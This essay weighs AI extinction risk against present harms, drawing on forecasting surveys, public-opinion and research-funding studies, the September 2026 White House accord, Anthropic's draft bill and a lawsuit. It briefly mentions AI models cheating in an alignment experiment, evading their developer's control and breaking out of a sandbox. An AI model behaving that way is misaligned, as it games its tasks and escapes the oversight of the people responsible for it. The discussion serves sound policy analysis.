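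Forecasters also consider harms much smaller than extinction. In the 2026 round, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and superforecasters gave 70%. The Minab strike had killed three times the 50-death threshold before the survey opened, so whether such an event has already happened depends on how much of that strike one blames on AI.

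*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. These risks involve both what AI systems can do and what companies and governments do with them.

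The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. *Catastrophic* has a different meaning here than in the panel's forecast, which sounds far less alarming. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, the researchers' summary, defines it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or intangible damage on the scale of civilization.

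More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is, because someone might favor a slowdown over a 1% chance of disaster, or over job losses.

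### How good have AI forecasts been?

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who sits on the institute's panel, had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

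The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize each, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

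Some forecasts were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. But the respondents underestimated the score on a test of hacking skills by 20 percentage points. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

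You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* makes the superforecasters' record look especially poor. On average, superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given a 9.7% chance that AI would reach the levels it did on four benchmarks by 2025, while the experts had given 24.6%. The four results are not fully independent, because faster general progress would raise all of them. Still, the superforecasters also gave the lowest estimates of the risk of extinction, and their record on the benchmarks might suggest that those estimates were too low as well.

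Their mistake matters to their forecasts of extinction, because faster progress makes superintelligence more likely to arrive this century. The panel's experts raised their estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 10% when they assumed rapid progress. But a forecaster who is right about how fast AI will improve can still be wrong about what it will do. Thorstad doubts that capable machines would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and high scores in mathematics don't show that they would.

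Forecasts of extinction are also nearly impossible to score. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a 95% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the outcome favors the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.05, which is almost no evidence. If humanity did die out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters can be scored on smaller events, such as AI accidents that kill 50 people, but a good record on these wouldn't guarantee good judgment about extinction.

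### Multiplying the chance by the deaths

People usually compare a certain harm with an uncertain one by multiplying the size of each by its probability. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A 1% chance of killing all of them gives 82 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A one-in-a-million chance gives 8,200.

For comparison, if deployed systems killed 1,000 people a year until 2100, about 75,000 people would die. The 1,000 figure is invented, since nobody has a reliable count.

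| Chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 | Expected deaths | Compared with 75,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | About 11,000 times as many |
| 1% | 82 million | About 1,100 times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | About 11 times as many |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | About a ninth as many |

The two dangers are equal if the forecast one has about a 1 in 109,000 chance of happening. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave estimates both above and below that figure, and no experiment can show which of them were right, so the calculation can't settle which danger is greater.

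The calculation counts only people alive now, so it does not depend on *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Critics often treat concern about extinction as a product of that view. Longtermists can make the stakes larger by adding the people who would never be born, but at 1% the stakes are already large enough without them.

The comparison understates present harms in two ways. It leaves out people jailed, bankrupted or forced out of their jobs because of deployed systems, and there is no agreed way to weigh wrongful arrests against deaths. It also assumes that present harms will stay the same size, but they are likely to grow, so a fair comparison would use forecasts for both kinds of harm. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70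 billion if it progresses rapidly.

### Is multiplying the right way to decide?

Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager points to a general weakness of this method, which Bostrom illustrated in 2009 with a story about a mugger. The mugger, who has no weapon, promises Pascal a huge reward tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, but however small a chance he gives it, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. If tiny probabilities of vast stakes always count in full, they outweigh everything else.

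The mugger in Pascal's mugging wins because he can keep raising the stakes. If we count only people alive today, the stakes here can't exceed 8.2 billion deaths, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction amounts to less than a hundredth of an expected death and can be ignored. The mugging objection is much stronger against sums that include quadrillions of possible future people. It is also a fair reason to distrust anyone who can't say why the chance is one in a thousand and not one in a billion, though that distrust doesn't show that the chance is zero.

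Another objection is that adding up harms ignores the claims of known victims. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man called Jones, trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. The staff can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. On this view, Robert Williams's claim not to spend a night in jail is no weaker because someone has multiplied a large number of possible future victims by a small probability.

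But extinction would kill each person, which is far worse for her than missing a goal. If the chance of extinction is 1%, every person on Earth has a serious complaint about being exposed to that risk, even when her complaint is considered on its own. If the chance is one in a million, her complaint is weak and Williams's is far stronger. Scanlon's approach therefore still requires a probability. It does support minimum obligations that no forecast should override. For example, a state that has wrongly jailed a man owes him release and compensation, even if it would rather spend the money on preventing extinction.

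The last objection is that effort should go where it can make a difference. An asteroid too large to deflect might be the greatest danger, and spending money on it would still be pointless. This is correct, and it means that the table above isn't enough to decide where to spend the next dollar. That decision depends on how much the dollar would reduce each harm.

Suppose a foundation has $10 million. It could pay for audits that stop 5,000 wrongful refusals of benefits, or for research that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. The research would prevent 82 expected deaths, and many people would think it the better choice. If the research lowered the chance by only one in 10 billion, it would prevent less than one expected death, and the audits would look much better. The foundation could check within a year or two whether the audits had worked, but it might never learn which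 figure was right for the research.

That is an advantage for work on present harms, but it isn't decisive. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fairer welfare model shows that careful work on present harms can fail too. Alignment research can also produce results that people can check, as MacDiarmid and his colleagues' experiment on cheating did, but nobody knows whether such results reduce the chance of extinction, or by how much.

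### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

Better incident counts might settle the dispute if it were mainly about present facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested this in *Why They Disagree*, using interviews released between 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, where scientists and executives often discuss AI. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI's risks and the premises behind them. Then they paired optimists with pessimists and looked for where their arguments conflicted.

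The models sorted these points into factual premises about what is true now, forecasts of what will be true, causal premises about what leads to what, and points about values or definitions. Koçak and colleagues separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear once the roots were resolved.

On existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements were causal, 25.7% were about forecasts, and 11.1% were about values. Only 19.0% were about present facts, although factual premises made up 38.6% of the arguments. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks people can't recover from an existential failure and so can't learn from it.

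Disputes over jobs had a similar pattern, and nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. Disputes over AI companions were different. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't contest evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness, but he doubted that a relationship with one could replace human company, and more data on loneliness wouldn't resolve that doubt.

Podcast guests are not a fair sample of people who argue about AI. Language models did the sorting, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. The labels are also an imperfect fit for the debate over where AI's harms lie, because someone like Gebru, who thinks that talk of superintelligence is hype and that AI companies are dangerous, is neither an optimist nor a pessimist in the usual sense. The study is therefore better evidence about the narrower debate over extinction.

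Causal claims and forecasts are both open to evidence, but an earlier experiment gives little hope that the two sides will converge soon. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought skeptics together with people concerned about existential risk. The two groups' forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much toward the other. The participants looked for questions whose answers would soon be known and might change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

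The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The skeptics' median estimate was a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group's was 40%.

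## Does attention to one danger draw it away from the other?

People who put very different odds on extinction could still support each other's work, unless progress on one danger hinders progress on the other, as the distraction claim holds. The technology writer Paris Marx made this claim again in October 2026, in an interview that Goodman (2026) published as *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*. The claim could be true of newspaper readers but not of legislators, so it needs separate tests for public concern, for money and research, and for law.

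### What people worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether attention to existential risk reduces public concern about AI's immediate harms. Between February and June 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data.

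One group of participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated AI's dangers and benefits, including how likely each was within ten years and how much it would matter.

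Reading about extinction made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, they rated AI's capacity to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher than the control group did.

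The closest result to a distraction effect came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This drop just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in all. Even if all were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so a single odd result isn't surprising.

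This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It can't show what months of coverage would do, because participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. Many had presumably read about AI doom before, so five more headlines may have added little. Participants could also rate both dangers as highly as they liked, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals, and leaves open whether attention to one danger draws funding, expertise and regulation away from the other.

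*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between messages about different AI risks. The survey, held on 20 and 21 October 2025, tested three messages on each of six themes with 1,063 Americans: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

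Trippenbach and colleagues also found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. They rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

A theme that most people find unpersuasive is unlikely to distract them from other dangers. But the survey measured how messages ranked against each other, not whether hearing about extinction makes anyone less willing to act on jobs. It also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation, so the ranking may have changed.

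Trippenbach's team is worried about extinction but wants to campaign on jobs and children to create "policy demand" for laws that would also reduce the larger risks. This reverses the distraction claim, since attention to present harms would help people who fear future ones. Supporters of the present-harm view have some reason to be wary, because a campaign could use a teenager's death to win public support and then use that support to seek rules for superintelligence.

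### Where the money and the researchers go

Researchers and foundation staff have limited time. If work on extinction risk attracted people and grants that would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination, opinion surveys wouldn't show it.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how far apart the two research communities are. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety (subjects such as loss of control) or AI ethics (subjects such as fairness and accountability). A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one field.

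Among researchers with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Roytburg and Miller also traced chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

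The separation is real, but Roytburg and Miller's word for it, "schism", is too strong. They found that 51% of these researchers had published work that matched keywords from both fields. They also stress that contact depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the share was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, whatever they study.

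The separation between ethics and safety research also doesn't show that either field took anything from the other. The conferences produced 2,959 pure ethics papers and 2,874 pure safety papers, so ethics research had not disappeared. Roytburg and Miller describe the distraction argument without trying to settle it.

Grants for work on present AI harms also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its yearly support for Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on rights, workers and democracy. In October 2025, ten foundations launched a similar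 program, Humanity AI, with $500 million over five years.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder of research on extreme AI risks, planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over the next five months. Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year. These figures cover different periods and are not totals for either field, so they can't show which side has more money. But they make it hard to argue that talk of extinction has left present harms without funding. Nobody can observe whether that funding would have grown even faster without such talk.

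Both sums are tiny compared with what companies spend on building AI. Meta alone spent about $72 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2025, roughly 700 times Humanity AI's yearly pledge. Even if the two research communities are competing for money, either could gain more from a small levy on the companies than from the other's whole budget.

### Did warnings of doom make the companies rich?

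Marcus complained in September that talk of extinction brings AI companies billions from investors. If he is right, the money raised through these warnings funds more of the systems that do harm now.

The early history supports him. In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who has spent his career warning about superintelligence, had helped DeepMind get funded and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Fear of AI persuaded some rich people to fund companies that would build it more carefully, and those companies now lead the industry.

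The later billions are much harder to attribute to fear. Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success attracted investors and that worry about extinction grew as development sped up. The dates fit this explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft announced its largest investment in the company, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023, two months before the pause letter.

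Companies whose leaders dismissed fears of extinction prospered too. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, called such fears absurd, and Meta still invested heavily in AI. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia has complained about doom-mongering, and Nvidia became the world's most valuable company. A fair test of Marcus's claim would compare how much investors paid for similar companies that did and did not issue warnings.

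Zephyr Teachout, a law professor and another critic of the industry, expects the opposite effect. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that investors avoid products that could bring ruinous lawsuits, so a company that had to tell them its product might destroy civilization would struggle to raise money. Both effects may exist, because a warning also advertises how powerful the product is. If so, the overall effect of warnings on investment depends on how much investors fear the courts, which depends partly on what laws the companies can obtain.

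### The charge of regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's 1971 statement of the theory of regulatory capture, that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry". A company can gain from a rule that seems to restrain it. If every developer had to pay for a $5 million audit, a firm with revenue of $10 billion would barely notice, but a rival with revenue of $10 million would spend half its revenue. Technology companies also know more about their products than officials do, so officials come to rely on them for advice.

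Gebru argues that the companies exaggerate their systems' powers so that lawmakers will let them police themselves. Teachout lists what they have asked for, including a federal regulator that deals only with AI, the removal of state laws, and immunity from the antitrust laws that stop competitors from colluding. Each request rests on the idea that AI is too unusual for ordinary law to handle. Amba Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that favors regulation. In the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she says that companies can no longer oppose every rule, so they now try to put themselves "in the driver's seat".

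People who want less regulation also make this charge. On a September 2026 program carried by the public television station TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, calls Anthropic's warnings regulatory capture. Gebru wants courts to apply existing law to the companies, while Sacks has worked to keep new rules voluntary. They can't both be right about the remedy, so the charge alone is a poor guide to policy.

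Fear of extinction is also not the industry's usual argument. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies and governments capture regulation, and found that the most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it means red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The European Commission used arguments of this kind in November 2025, when it proposed delaying by up to 16 months the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. This was a loss for people worried about discrimination in hiring, and it resulted from complaints about the burden on business.

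### The accord and the leaked bill

Capture and distraction are separate claims. Companies could write the rules on extinction risk to suit themselves while the law on hiring stayed the same. Evidence for distraction would have to show that lawmakers gave up protection against present harms because they were dealing with extinction risk.

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories allow in the text that "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.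 Trump also backed faster construction of data centers despite local opposition at the same event, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Gebru has a strong case that this was self-policing, since Trump used the term himself. But September's warnings didn't cause the lack of binding law. In June Trump had already signed an executive order stating that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks helped keep the testing scheme voluntary. In August Forlini (2026) reported that the White House would not publish its framework for testing models and would show it only to companies that might take part. People who feared extinction also failed to get the enforceable rules they wanted.

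The draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress is a better test, because the company chose its terms. Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result.

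*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

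Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted in law, that some of the company's ideas were too new to write into a bill, and that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws. A draft can reasonably leave things out, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company would accept.

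The draft fits the theory of capture well, since the company that warns most loudly proposed rules that would be hard to enforce against it. It fits the distraction claim badly, because it would override state laws on the most powerful models, such as California's SB 53, but spare laws on child safety and some other subjects. People who fear catastrophe stood to lose the most, and they led the protests.

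The bill's definition of danger leaves out present harms. Robodebt and the Minab strike both did harm on the scale it requires, but neither involved any of the three causes it lists. Whether passing such a bill would distract from present harms depends on what Congress does next. If Congress then considered AI dealt with, people harmed by welfare software would be no better protected than before.

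### The lawsuit and the delay

Teachout says that ordinary law can handle even extreme danger, and a group of nonprofits led by example soon after. On 12 November, Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organization, and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own executives that AI could threaten humanity.

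The case shows that the warnings can hurt the companies that issue them, because plaintiffs can quote an executive who says on television that the product might kill everyone. Filing a suit is easy, though, and a state judge may well hesitate to halt an industry under a consumer-protection law. The suit also shows a traditional consumer group acting on the fear of superintelligence, although the distraction claim suggests that such groups and that fear would be rivals.

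On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

A company that used fear only as advertising would have little reason to hold back its own product. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, so Gebru's complaint about self-policing applies here too. The delay may also do little to reduce the danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated that postponing the training would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay does little for someone a hiring program has rejected, but it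 doesn't make her worse off. The better filters might protect people from fraud and hacking now.

### Have lawmakers dropped present harms?

Narayanan once accepted the distraction claim but has given it up. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes him saying he was wrong about both individual opinion and the coalitions that influence policy. His main example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and directed agencies to deal with discrimination, fraud and effects on workers. Narayanan thinks each coalition benefited from the other, though they were generally unwilling to work together. Both lost when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

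Britain offers the best example of severe dangers drawing official attention away from present injustices. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Fear of superintelligence may not have been the reason, because the government was also stressing crime, national security and economic growth at the time.

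People worried about extinction have their own distraction claim. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that work on bias turned American conservatives against the word "safety", so they wouldn't listen to warnings about extinction. This is an observation about politics in Washington that no measurements support, and it deserves the same caution as the original claim.

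Politicians can take up both causes. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has campaigned for workers for decades, hosted a panel in 2026 on AI's existential threat. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, treated this as a turn to doomerism. But an AI researcher who took part told Democracy Now! that he agreed with virtually everything Sanders said about mass unemployment, human disempowerment and possible extinction. Sanders's example would be evidence that one danger distracts from the other only if he now did less for workers.

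### Which remedies help with both dangers

Even if each side thinks the other's fear exaggerated, they may want the same law.

| Remedy | Harm from deployed systems | Loss of control over a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | Compensates victims and makes companies more careful | Discourages recklessness, but no one can collect damages after extinction |
| Independent audits | Can find biased or faulty decisions | Can test whether models escape containment |
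| Incident reporting | Reveals errors that victims can't see | Gives warning through smaller failures |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Helps officials who report unlawful decisions | Helps employees who see dangerous tests |
| Ban on a particular use | Ends that use directly | Has little effect in most cases |
| Pause in training | Leaves existing systems running | Gives researchers more time |

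Liability has the broadest appeal. Teachout wants state attorneys general and private citizens to be able to sue, so that an industry that captured one federal agency would still face many other enforcers. This matters equally to victims of present harms and to anyone who doubts that a single regulator would stand up to a company close to building superintelligence. The weakness of liability is that penalties come late. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay at least $12 billion over claims that it had designed its social media to addict children. In Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026), Kak said that governments can't rely on fines or lawsuits after the harm is done.

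Audits help both sides only if the auditors look for both kinds of problem. An auditor who checks whether an agent can break out of its sandbox won't notice that it rejects applicants over 40. The auditors in the White House accord examine the developers' controls, while many of the injustices happen at the agencies and employers that use the software. Both sides also need auditors who don't depend on the goodwill of the companies they audit. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI warned that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price.

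Deciding what reporting rules should cover raises a similar problem. A rule limited to disasters would miss cases where someone is wrongly refused a benefit, and a rule that excludes incidents during testing would miss another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

A ban on a particular use of AI, such as Detroit's rule against arresting anyone on a face-recognition match alone, mainly helps people whom that use could harm and hardly affects what a laboratory trains next. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be an exception. A pause in training has the opposite limitation, because Detroit's police could go on using their software throughout it.

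### Where the sides really compete

The hardest conflict is over whether rival companies should be allowed to agree to slow down. Many people who fear superintelligence want the leading labs to stop together, but antitrust law may prevent this. Teachout thinks that companies can share safety information without antitrust immunity, and that immunity would let them form a cartel. If four companies agreed to limit training, they could also agree, openly or not, to keep prices high and newcomers out. People who see concentrated power as the main harm would think this remedy makes the problem worse.

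Federal bills create another conflict, because companies often want state laws removed in return for accepting national rules. A person who thinks extinction is likely might give up a state's law on hiring software to get a strong federal law on the most dangerous models. A job applicant would then lose her right to sue. Anthropic's draft spared some state laws, but the next bill might not.

The sides also disagree about models that anyone can download. Outside researchers can examine such a model for bias without asking its developer's permission, and small companies can use it without depending on a large one. But a developer can't recall a downloaded model that turns out to help people make weapons, and can't stop anyone from removing its safeguards. Lawmakers could restrict only the strongest models, but the two sides would then have to agree on which models are dangerous enough to restrict,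 and that depends on the forecasts they already dispute.
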